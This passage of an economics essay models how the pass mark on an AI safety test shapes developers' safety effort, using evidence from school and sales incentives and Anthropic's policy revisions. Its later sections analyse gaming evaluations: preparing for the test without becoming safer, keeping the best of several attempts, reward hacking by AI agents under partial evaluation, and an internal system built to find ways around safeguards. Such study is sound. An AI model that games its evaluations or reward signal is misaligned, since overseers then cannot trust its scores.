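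No Child Left Behind, a US law of 2001, penalised schools if too few of their pupils reached a fixed score. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2021), in *A Quantitative Framework for Analyzing the Distributional Effects of Incentive Schemes*, studied what happened when the law took effect in North Carolina in the 2002–03 school year. They used earlier results to predict what each fourth-grader would have scored in mathematics without the law, then compared the prediction with the actual score.

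The gains were largest for pupils whose predicted score was about equal to the pass mark, and smaller for pupils further away in either direction. The same pattern appears among pupils in the same classroom, so differences in class size or teacher quality can't explain it. Macartney and colleagues conclude that teachers put more effort into pupils near the pass mark, although they could not observe effort directly. Their model of teachers' choices, fitted to 89,271 pupils, closely reproduces the pattern.

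This is good evidence for the first two predictions, but part of the hump seems to be effort moved from some pupils to others. Some pupils far from the mark did worse than predicted, and the model suggests that helping one pupil made it harder to help the rest of the class. A hump can therefore be much larger than the increase in total effort.

Effort also peaks at a slightly different point than the simplest theory predicts. In that theory, teachers work hardest on pupils who can expect to score exactly at the mark with the extra help. In North Carolina, the pupils who got the most help could expect to score about 3 points above it. Macartney and colleagues suggest that teachers were guarding against a bad result on the day. Those 3 points are about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, which would be 8 points in the running example. If AI developers were equally cautious, the mark that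 drew the most effort would be about 62 instead of 70, and nearly four in five models would pass.

Other school systems show similar behaviour. Reback (2008), in *Teaching to the rating*, studied Texas in the 1990s, where a school's rating depended on how many pupils passed. A pupil's better score therefore helped the school only if it turned a fail into a pass. Macartney and colleagues list his work among several studies in which schools focused on pupils close to the target at the expense of others. They also list Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach's study of Chicago, which found gains among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest.

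### A bonus that helped the best pupils most

A more recent programme in North Carolina produced a different pattern. From 2015–16, the state paid teachers of Advanced Placement courses (university-level classes taught in high school) $50 for each pupil who scored at least 3 out of 5 in the final exam. Rahman (2026), in *The Effects of Capped Piece-Rate Teacher Bonuses*, compared the same teachers before and after the bonus began. The share of enrolments that ended in a pass rose by 2.4 percentage points. The gains were concentrated in scores of 4 and 5, even though teachers earned no more for those scores than for a 3.

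Rahman offers two explanations. Teachers may focus on marginal pupils when threatened with sanctions, but try to improve their lessons for everyone when offered a reward. Or the teachers may not have known which pupils were marginal, because an outside body writes the exam and classroom results predict exam scores imperfectly.

The second explanation fits the theorem. When noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, an extra point of effort on a pupil 10 points from the mark is worth 61 percent as much as on a pupil exactly at the mark. When the standard deviation is 30, it is worth 95 percent as much, so there is little reason to favour pupils near the mark. An AI developer that can't predict its score on a private test may likewise improve safety generally instead of working on the cases nearest the pass mark.

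The programme also gives clear evidence about rewards that people are sure to get. The state capped each teacher's bonus at $3,500 a year, which a teacher reached with 70 passes. Rahman found no sign that the programme changed the results of teachers who had averaged that many passes before it began. The effects were largest where teachers started with fewer passing pupils and more failing ones.

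### Schools that were sure to pass or sure to fail

An earlier North Carolina scheme was closer to a deployment gate, because the whole school passed or failed. Teachers received $750 if their school's test scores grew by a required amount, and another $750 if growth exceeded that amount by more than 10 percent. In *The Missing Link*, Ahn (2013) inferred effort from teachers' absences. Teachers also miss work because of illness or bad weather, so Ahn used only the part of absence that varied with the incentives.

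Teachers' effort was low where the bonus was nearly certain or nearly hopeless. It peaked where the expected bonus was about $870, or 58 percent of the $1,500 maximum. For bell-curve noise, the theorem predicts a peak at even odds of winning the full bonus, which would be worth $750. The observed peak was close to that, though again slightly on the easy side. Raising the expected bonus from nothing to $850 increased effort by about 13 percent, but pupils' scores rose by only about 3 to 4 percent of a standard deviation.

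This supports the second prediction more directly than the classroom evidence does, because it compares schools by their chance of passing. It is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because schools that almost always qualify differ in many ways from schools that never do, and Ahn had too little data from before the scheme to compare each school with its own past. Ahn also assumed a bell-shaped incentive in his main equation, although a less restrictive version gave results consistent with that shape.

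Texas high schools in the 1990s faced harsher consequences. According to Education Next (2022), a school rated Low-Performing faced an evaluation that could lead to layoffs, forced reorganisation or closure, and local newspapers often printed the ratings across a full page. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues found in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* that schools at risk of this rating raised their pupils' scores on the tests that counted. Those pupils were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25, so the schools had taught them something of lasting value.

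Pressure to win a higher rating had no overall effect, and it did large harm to the later education and earnings of the lowest-scoring pupils. Comparing the two ratings can't show how much of the difference in their effects came from where the marks were set, because the stakes also differed. Missing the lower rating could lead to a school's closure.

### What sellers do before and after they meet a quota

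Many companies pay sales staff a bonus for reaching a quota, a set amount of sales in a quarter or a year. Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, studied 348 people who sold office equipment for a large American company between 1999 and 2001. Each received a salary and a 1.5 percent commission on all sales, plus $1,500 for meeting the quota in any of the first three quarters and $4,000 for meeting the annual quota. The company paid an extra 3 percent commission on sales beyond the annual quota.

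A seller's distance from the quota changes during the year, so researchers can compare the same person at different distances. Chung and colleagues build on work by Steenburgh suggesting that sellers may ease off when the quota is almost met or far out of reach, and work hardest when they are unsure of meeting it. They found that bonuses raised productivity in every group of sellers. Quarterly bonuses helped weak performers most, by keeping them within reach of the annual quota. A limited release for models below the full pass mark could play the same role for AI developers.

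The extra commission kept the best performers productive after they had met their quotas. Chung and colleagues contrast this with a company studied by Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair, where sales above a ceiling earned nothing more and the most productive sellers held back. That company also raised a seller's future quotas after a good period, which gave everyone a reason to sell less. Both cases fit the prediction that people reduce their effort once they have safely met a mark, unless they can gain by exceeding it.

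Sellers at the office-equipment company met their annual quota about half the time, which is also the pass rate at which the invented AI developer works hardest. The match proves little, since the company may have chosen its quotas for other reasons.

Sales figures can also mislead, because a seller close to a deadline can bring forward an order that would have come later. According to Chung and colleagues, Paul Oyer used total sales across many industries and concluded that this shifting outweighed any benefit from quotas. Steenburgh used records for individual sellers and found that the gain from extra effort was larger.

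*Bonuses versus Commissions* (2013) reports that productivity rose significantly when a pharmaceutical company replaced quota bonuses with an equivalent commission in 458 sales territories. A commission pays for every sale, so it motivates even sellers who are far from a quota, which may explain the result. But the study compared two kinds of reward rather than two quota levels, so it doesn't show where a quota should be set.

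### Does moving the mark toward the middle raise the total?

None of these studies moved the mark while keeping the reward the same, so they support the third prediction only indirectly. If people near the mark work hardest, setting it where most people score should raise total effort, provided that effort still varies with distance from the mark in the same way and the extra effort isn't diverted from elsewhere.

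Macartney and colleagues use their model to simulate higher pass marks than North Carolina's real one, which was at about the 5th percentile of predicted scores. In the simulation, raising the mark from the 20th percentile to the 40th increases average effort by 0.06 standard deviations of the test score, and raising it to the 60th adds another 0.04.

The second increase seems to come from a larger bonus, so it isn't clear evidence against the theorem. If predicted scores follow a bell curve, about as many pupils are near the 60th percentile as near the 40th, so effort should be about the same at both marks with the same bonus. But Macartney and colleagues hold the total cost of the scheme constant, so when a harder mark reduces the number of passes, they raise the bonus for each one. They say that without this adjustment, average effort would fall as the mark rose through the upper part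 of the range.

The running example shows how much the adjustment can matter. In the last two columns of the table, the reward for passing changes with the mark so that the average payout per developer stays at 50.

| Pass mark | Effort if a pass is always worth 100 | Reward that keeps the average payout at 50 | Effort with that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.5 | 69 | 5.8 |
| 70 | 10.0 | 100 | 10.0 |
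| 76 | 6.0 | 134 | 12.7 |
| 80 | 2.0 | 169 | 14.6 |

When a fixed budget is split among those who pass, a pass mark well above the typical score draws more effort, because the few who pass each receive more. A safety regulator has no such budget, so the second column is usually the better guide, except when a pass is worth more because fewer rivals have one.

The simulation also can't independently test the theorem, because its assumptions guarantee a peak: the noise follows a bell curve, and teachers weigh the chance of a pass against the effort required. The simulation does show that a hump-shaped curve estimated from real classrooms implies sizeable gains from raising a very low mark.

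In another simulation, each pupil's pass mark depends on their own earlier score. Average effort is up to 10 percent higher than under a common pass mark, because more pupils have a pass mark they can reach.

### The challenge from hard goals

Research on goal-setting suggests otherwise. In many experiments, a large share of them by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, people given a specific, difficult goal generally did better than people given an easy goal or told to do their best. Performance tends to rise with difficulty as long as people are able to make progress and stay committed to the goal. If AI developers behaved this way, a pass mark well above the typical score would draw more safety work than one near it.

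The condition about commitment removes part of the conflict, since a pass mark that is too hard fails because developers give up on it. The rewards also differ. Someone who accepts a difficult goal in an experiment can fall just short and still have done well, often for the same pay, but a developer that falls just short of the pass mark gets nothing.

But teachers under real pass marks responded to more than money and penalties. North Carolina also labelled pupils above a much higher score "superior", a label that carried no reward under No Child Left Behind. Macartney and colleagues still found a second, smaller rise in effort around that score, as if teachers valued it two thirds as much as the official mark. Schools may have wanted to show parents that their stronger pupils were gaining too.

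Narrowly failing may itself motivate. Ahn and Vigdor (2012), in *How salient are performance incentives in education?*, compared North Carolina schools that had just missed the bonus with schools that had just earned it. The two groups were nearly alike and should have expected about the same return from working harder the next year, but the schools that had just missed made unusually large gains. Developers that narrowly fail a gate might likewise put more work into their next models than the theorem predicts, which is a reason to lean toward a slightly harder mark. The comparison provides little evidence about marks that nearly everyone misses by a wide margin.

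The challenge is therefore strongest for targets that carry no penalty for missing them. AILuminate's Excellent grade blocks no releases, so it works more like a goal than a requirement, and its difficulty may do some good if developers care about earning it. Once a release depends on the score, a developer has to decide whether more safety work is worth paying for, and the evidence from bonuses and quotas becomes the better guide. That evidence suggests only that effort is low when the target is very easy or very hard and higher somewhere in between, and it does not locate the peak to within a few points.

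### A comparable test for AI developers

A developer working on several hazards divides its effort among them, much as a teacher does among pupils. Suppose a regulator required a minimum score in each of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories. Researchers could use the developer's earlier models to estimate a new model's score in each category, then check whether the actual scores exceeded the estimates most in categories where the estimate was close to the minimum. That would test the first two predictions. The researchers would need a second, private set of questions to distinguish safer models from models trained to do well on the test. They should also look for categories that got worse, in case the developer had only shifted effort from one category to another.

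Testing the third prediction would require developers to face different pass marks on the same test for the same reward. A large company could arrange this by setting different pass marks for its product teams to get permission to launch. A comparison between countries that used the same test with different pass marks would be rougher, because access to a large market is worth more than access to a small one.

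In the running example, effort differs by only 4 points between pass marks of 70 and 76, so researchers would need nearly 100 independent models at each mark to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Measuring effort by recorded spending or staff time on safety might require fewer models, if companies reported those figures honestly.

Researchers would also need to test at least three marks, because two can't reveal a peak. In the example, developers put in equal effort at marks of 56 and 76, so comparing only those two would suggest that the mark makes no difference. Adding a third group at 70 would show the peak. If developers worked harder at 76 than at 70, with the value of a pass unchanged and only a small minority of models passing, that would be strong evidence against using the theorem to set safety marks.

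## What developers want besides a pass

In the contest model, a developer cares only about the prize for passing and the cost of effort. Real developers also care about what customers and recruits think of them, how useful their models are, and what they can do with a model that fails. Some of these concerns change how much work a pass mark draws but leave the best mark at the typical score, while others move it. (Developers can also work on the test score itself instead of on safety, which raises separate problems.)

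### Rewards for safety itself

Suppose each point of expected safety earns the developer an extra b, whether or not the model passes. The developer then adds effort until

V·f(t) + b = c′(e)

The extra b is the same at every gap, so effort is still greatest at the peak. In the running example, a b of 1 raises effort at the best mark from 10 points to about 12.5. The best mark also rises, from 70 to 72.5, and the gap stays at zero. A badly placed mark does less damage, because the developer does at least 2.5 points of work even if it has no chance of passing.

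Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a reward of this kind in hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this was the reason. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media. He gives no figures, and his company benefits from this reputation, so the size of b is unknown.

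Customers can pay for a model's safety only if they can buy the model, so the developer may earn the extra 1 per point only when its model passes. In that case, a slightly easier mark works best, about 0.9 points below the expected score, because it makes the reward more likely.

Liability for harm works in a similar way, except that it also makes a release less valuable. Suppose a released model exposes its developer to expected damages of 30, and each point of safety work reduces them by 1. The most effort any pass mark can induce is then 9.2 points, slightly less than without liability. If each point reduces the damages by 2, that maximum rises to 12.1. Tsoy finds the same two opposing effects in a model of the AI supply chain. Making the provider of a model liable for accidents increases investment in safety only if that investment can remove enough of the cost.

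### When safety makes the product less useful

Safety work can also reduce what a release is worth. A model that refuses more requests may lose customers, and longer testing gives rivals time to sell first. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points to act on its mission.

Suppose each point of effort lowers the value of a release by k. The developer's average payoff becomes

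(1 − F(t))(V − ke) − c(e)

Drugov and colleagues don't cover this case, so what follows is a new derivation and not a published result. The developer adds effort until

f(t)(V − ke) − k(1 − F(t)) = c′(e)

The first term is the gain from a better chance of passing. The second is the loss in the product's value, multiplied by the chance of passing because a developer can't sell a model that fails.

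At the mark that draws the most effort, a small change in the mark leaves effort unchanged. So one can hold e fixed, differentiate the left-hand side with respect to t, and set the result to zero. That gives

−f′(t)/f(t) = k/(V − ke)

The right-hand side is positive, so the density must be falling at the best gap, which puts the mark above the mode. At the mode the density is flat, so a slightly stricter mark hardly changes how often an extra point of effort decides the result. But it makes a pass less likely, which reduces the sales the developer can expect to lose by making its model safer.

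For the bell curve in the running example, the condition becomes t = 100k/(100 − ke).

| Value lost per point of effort (k) | Best pass mark | Points above the expected score | Effort, in points | Chance of passing | Effort if the mark equals the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 69.1 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 46% | 7.9 |
| 3 | 68.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 36% | 4.8 |
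| 5 | 69.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 27% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 71.4 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 17% | 0 |

The loss of value has a large effect on effort but almost none on the best mark, because as k rises, the expected score falls and the best gap widens by nearly as much. In every row, a regulator that kept the mark at 70 without knowing k would get within a tenth of a point of the most effort possible. The result is this close partly because of luck in the choice of numbers.

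A regulator that kept lowering the mark to match the typical score would do worse. When k is 8, it would end up with a mark of 60 and no safety work. At that point, one more point of effort would raise the developer's expected revenue by about 4 by making a pass more likely, and lower it by about 4 by making the product less attractive. So if developers score lower than expected, the regulator should find out whether safety work is hurting their products before it relaxes the mark.

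### What a failed model is still worth

So far a developer whose model fails gets nothing for it. If a failed model is still worth U, the average payoff is

U + (1 − F(t))(V − U) − c(e)

The prize for passing is now only V − U, the extra value a pass brings. The best gap stays at the mode, but effort falls in proportion to the prize. If using a failed model inside the company is worth 40 to the developer, the best mark drops from 70 to 66 and effort drops from 10 points to 6. If failing only delays the release, and the delay reduces the model's value by 30 percent, the best mark is 63 and effort is 3 points.

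Internal use matters because a developer can use a capable model to write code and do research without ever selling it. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to discuss an internal model publicly within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. This includes, at a minimum, any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The promise requires only disclosure, so Anthropic keeps the value of internal use. A gate that also covered internal use would remove that value and give developers more reason to pass.

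Sales in other countries have the same effect. If 40 of the 100 comes from places without a gate, a developer collects it whatever the test result, and only the other 60 depends on passing. A developer could also leave the gated market and use its staff and computers elsewhere. In the running example, a developer that could earn 20 elsewhere would stay if the mark were 70, which pays 30 on average, but leave if it were 76, which pays 9. Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their rules, including the evidence they require, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

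Developers sometimes hold back a model even when no outside rule requires it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a delay in training. A developer that cared only about the prize would not do this. Anthropic may be avoiding harm for its own sake or protecting its reputation, or it may be trying to influence legislation, since Amodei, its CEO, announced the steps in an essay that also proposed principles for an AI law.

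### When two companies share the work

Many companies sell products built on another developer's model, so the safety of one product can depend on two firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, models this as a game. First, the maker of a general-purpose model and the specialist that adapts it agree how to split the revenue. The maker then chooses a level of safety, and the specialist can add more. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing.

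In the simplest version, the product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the maker. The specialist must comply or lose its revenue, so the maker can leave the work to it. If the equal revenue split stands, the maker does no safety work and its profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist does all the work for a profit of about 0.005. The product reaches only 0.49, slightly less safe than before the rule. If the firms can renegotiate, the maker does half the work in return for about 88 percent of the revenue, but the product is no safer.

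A weaker rule can do more damage. If the two firms split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and a minimum of 0.38 makes it almost a quarter less safe. Below 0.375, the maker earns more by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum below the unregulated level will backfire under any split that gives both firms a share. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the maker takes more of the revenue.

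Minimum safety levels for both firms can help everyone. If the maker must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms would have liked this outcome without regulation, but they couldn't trust each other to deliver it. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue it brings in, so once the maker had invested, the specialist would earn more by cutting back. The rule prevents this, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies call for regulation of their own industry. But a minimum above 2 would cost the two firms more than the product earns, however they split the revenue.

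The dangerous pass marks are those just below the level of safety that products already reach. A regulator could easily choose one by aiming for the typical score from before the requirement, estimating it slightly too low, and applying the mark only to the company that sells the finished product.

Weak rules don't backfire in the supply chain that Tsoy models, with its one provider and several competing firms. The difference comes down largely to what the downstream firm does when the maker cuts back:

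- In the game between maker and specialist, an unregulated specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the maker has done. If the maker skips some safety work, the product becomes less safe and earns less. A rule that forces the specialist to fill the gap makes skipping cheap.
- In Tsoy's model, each firm that invests in safety has a target that it finds worth reaching, and it makes up any shortfall without being told to. A minimum below that target changes nothing.

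The firms also settle payment at different times. The maker and the specialist agree on their split before either does any safety work, so the maker keeps the same share even if it does less of that work. Tsoy's provider bargains over fees after investing, and a less safe model earns it lower fees.

The risk in Tsoy's model comes from strict rules. A minimum above the firms' target makes the AI model more expensive for them to use, which shrinks the gain that they and the provider bargain over. If the gain becomes too small, the firms stop using the AI model, or their fees no longer cover what the provider has spent on safety. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety investment never makes an AI model less useful. If it does, firms will stop using it at a lower minimum than his model implies.

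Whether a weak rule backfires therefore depends on whether companies that build on a model would fix its safety problems unprompted. That probably varies by industry. A hospital supplier facing lawsuits may well fix them, while a two-person company selling a writing assistant may lack the skills. A regulator can make this matter less by setting a minimum for the model's maker too. In Tsoy's model, an affordable minimum on the maker never lowers the final level of safety. In a numerical example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a minimum on the maker alone made all three products slightly safer.

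### Rewriting a self-imposed limit

A developer that sets its own pass mark can change it. Suppose everyone at the company thinks there is an even chance that it would relax the mark after a failure and release the model anyway. A failed model is then worth 50 on average, so passing adds only 50. The best mark falls to 65 and effort to 5 points. The expectation alone weakens the incentive, even if the company never relaxes the mark.

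Anthropic has the best-documented history of such changes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original September 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

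Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
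- The political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and government action on AI safety was slow.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

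Contest theory would predict trouble with a requirement that a company has little hope of meeting. Anthropic's account of the easier requirements also fits the theory. The company says its old policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, including software that blocks content related to chemical and biological weapons, and that it could afford them. It considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. It now describes its commitments as difficult but achievable. This is weak evidence for the theory, because it is one company's explanation of its own decision.

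Competition was the other part of the explanation. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the running example, close rivals raise k because a developer loses more sales for every week it spends on safety.

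Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

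The promise to match careful rivals could fail because of one careless company. If every developer made this promise, they could all be strict or all be lax and still keep it. A pass mark that binds all of them would determine which happens, much as minimums on both firms do in the game between maker and specialist. Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers.

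Critics took the change as evidence that voluntary limits don't hold. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. In its defence, Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, which is better than lowering a mark after a model has missed it.

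An earlier and smaller change is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, on 14 May 2025, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic relaxed the standard to meet it, but the suspicion wouldn't have arisen if an outside regulator had set the standard.

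The new policy also relies on public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on and can miss without having to hold back a model. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that found ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of reaching this goal by January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October. That is consistent with a target that was neither certain to be met nor out of reach, but a company that chooses its own goals can also choose ones it already knows how to reach. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

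In April 2026 the company clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. It paused general releases in November, nine months after giving up its commitment to do so. A developer may stay careful after dropping a binding limit, but a regulator can't count on that when setting a pass mark, because the developer can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

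## Passing the test without becoming safer

The theorem about pass marks is about scores, and raising a score need not make the model safer. In the examples so far, each extra point of effort has raised the score and also made the model a point safer. But a developer can also prepare for the test, which here means doing any work that raises the score without making the model safer in use. It can also take the test several times and keep the best result, or build its model in a way that makes the result less predictable.

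### Safety work and test preparation

Suppose a developer does s points of safety work and g points of test preparation. Its expected score is 60 + s + g, but its true expected safety is 60 + s. Each point of either kind of work narrows the gap to the pass mark by one point, so it is worth V·f(t). The developer does more of each until its marginal cost reaches that value. Since f(t) is highest at the mode, setting the pass mark there gives the developer the strongest incentive to do both safety work and test preparation.

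The table applies this to the running example, assuming that separate teams do the two kinds of work and that preparation costs 0.2g², the same as safety work.

| Pass mark | Safety work if preparation is impossible | Safety work if preparation is possible | Preparation | Models that pass, with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 70 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 80 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50% |

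At pass marks of 60 and 70, preparing for the test replaces some safety work because the developer becomes more confident of passing. At 80, preparation increases safety work because it brings a mark that was out of reach close enough to make safety work worthwhile too.

A regulator that raised its pass mark as typical scores rose would end up with a mark of 80 and get the full 10 points of safety work. But the typical model would score 80 when its true level was only 70, which is a serious error if 80 is also the acceptable level of safety. If the noise is real variation between models, 50 of every 100 models would pass and 34 of those would be false passes, the same result as a mark of 70 with scores that weren't inflated.

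### When preparation takes all the effort

Safety work and test preparation may also compete for the same engineers and computers. Suppose the cost depends only on the total amount of work, w, and equals 0.2w². A unit of work raises the score by 1 point if spent on safety or 1.1 points if spent on preparation, so developers put all their work into preparation. The pass mark that produces the most work is about 72. At that mark, every developer does 11 units of work and half of the models pass, but average true safety is 60, the same as with no gate.

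When making a model safer and raising its test score without making it safer draw on the same pool of resources, a developer may put all its effort into whichever is slightly easier. When separate teams do the two and each gets steadily harder, the developer does some of both, and more of the easier one.

Rewards for safety itself, such as a good reputation, discourage test preparation. If each point of true safety earns the developer an extra 1 and the mark is at the peak, the developer does only safety work as long as preparation yields less than about 25 percent more points per unit than safety work does. With the mark 10 points below the expected score, preparation would have to yield about 40 percent more. Preparation is therefore most tempting when the mark is at the peak, because a point of score is worth most there, while the reputation is worth the same wherever the mark is set.

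In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks shift their effort toward the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI. The agent in its model is the AI system in training, but the same mathematics applies to the company that builds it. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. It gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to what the designer wants. A quality outside the evaluation keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight, so it gets too little effort.

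Suppose two qualities are equally important but only one is tested, λ is one half, and quality grows with the square root of effort. If the test gives the tested quality its correct weight, that quality gets 80 percent of the effort instead of 50. This is a milder failure than pure preparation because the work on the tested hazard is real, but the untested hazard gets too little effort.

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as AI systems use more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and many of those pairs can go wrong in ways that neither tool does alone. The share of qualities that evaluation covers shrinks toward zero unless spending on it grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. This assumes that testers pay separately to measure each quality. A test of complete tasks might catch many of these failures at once, but testers would learn less about their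 causes.

### The best of five attempts

If a developer can take the test n times and only the best result counts, the relevant noise is the largest of n draws. For independent attempts, its density is n·f(x)·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. With five attempts and normal noise, this density peaks about 1.06 standard deviations above the peak for a single attempt, and about 54 percent of developers pass a mark set there. The table assumes that extra attempts are free.

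| Attempts | Mark that draws the most effort | Effort at that mark | Chance of passing | Effort if the mark stays at 70 | Chance of passing at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 10.0 | 50% | 10.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 77 | 12.2 | 52% | 10.0 | 75% |
| 5 | 86 | 15.2 | 54% | 7.0 | 91% |

Retries reduce safety effort when the regulator doesn't adjust the pass mark for them. If the mark stays at 70, a developer with five attempts cuts its effort by almost a third and still passes nine times in ten. If the regulator raises the mark to 86, effort rises to 15 points, because the best of five results varies less than a single result, so extra effort improves the chance of passing by more.

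The meaning of a pass depends on where the noise comes from. If the five attempts are five runs of the test on one model, a developer facing the pass mark of 86 has a model with a true safety level of about 75 but reports a best score that averages about 87. If the attempts are five separately trained models and the test measures safety exactly, the best model's true level averages about 87. For repeated runs on one model, the regulator would do better to average the five results. The developer would then put in about 19 points of effort to meet a pass mark of 76.

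Selective submission already happens on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best score is on average about 2 standard deviations above their true level. This is evidence that developers use retries when they can get them, but Chatbot Arena cannot block a release, so the finding doesn't show how developers would behave on a test that can.

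The response since then has been modest. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent testing, which cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. But they list as an open question whether charging developers for each submission, as a leaderboard might, favours those that submit most. In their simulation of the AI market, a published score can rise but never fall, which they say is how public reporting works. Over the simulation's 40 rounds, the published score of a model that never improved would drift about 2.2 standard deviations of the measurement noise above its true value.

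### Developers that choose their own luck

Drugov and colleagues take the noise as given, but a developer that gambles on an untested safety method is choosing a wider spread of results. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, study contests in which players choose their risk as well as their effort. Their opening example is the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a competition for the best locomotive. One entrant used a horse, which was predictable, and another used an untried design that could have failed badly.

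In their model, each player chooses an effort level and then adds any noise it likes, as long as the noise averages zero and the result never falls below zero. The organiser gives prizes by rank, with no pass mark. The same reasoning extends to a pass mark, but the following calculation is new.

Suppose a lone developer in the running example can arrange any gamble, as long as the average result equals its expected score and no result is below 60. If its expected score is below the pass mark, its best gamble yields either exactly the pass mark or 60. If the mark is m points above 60 and the developer puts in e points of effort, it passes with probability e/m. Its best effort is then 250/m points, unless that exceeds m, in which case it puts in m points and passes for certain.

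| Pass mark | Effort if the noise is fixed | Effort if the developer chooses its luck | Chance of passing if it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 76 | 6.0 | 15.6 | 98% |
| 80 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 63% |
| 90 | almost 0 | 8.3 | 28% |

If a developer can choose how noisy its results are, a mark that is too high does far less harm, because the developer can always give itself a fair chance of reaching it. But the advice to look for the peak in past scores becomes useless. Results pile up exactly on the mark wherever it is, so the regulator would only find the mark it had already set. No real developer can control its results this finely, but a cluster of scores just above the mark should still make a regulator suspect that developers are partly choosing the noise.

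The calculation also supports a moderate mark, because the developer gambles only when the mark is above about 76. Similarly, Fang and Noe (2018), in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, find that low standards in contests for promotions and grades weaken the motive to take risks, so the most able contestants win more often. However, *Skewing the odds*, a study of contests for identical prizes, finds that weak contestants do not always choose high-risk strategies, and that the best strategies tend to win by small margins and lose by large ones.

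A limit on losses would help. In an early draft, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022) found that a suitable "stop-loss" rule on risk-taking can get players to make the greatest feasible effort. Suppose the lone developer may not take any gamble that could leave it more than 5 points below its expected score. The highest mark it is certain to meet then rises from about 76 to 80, and its effort rises from about 16 points to 20. Such a rule would be difficult to enforce, because the regulator would have to judge what could have gone wrong with a model as well as what did go wrong.

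### What survives of the advice on rewards

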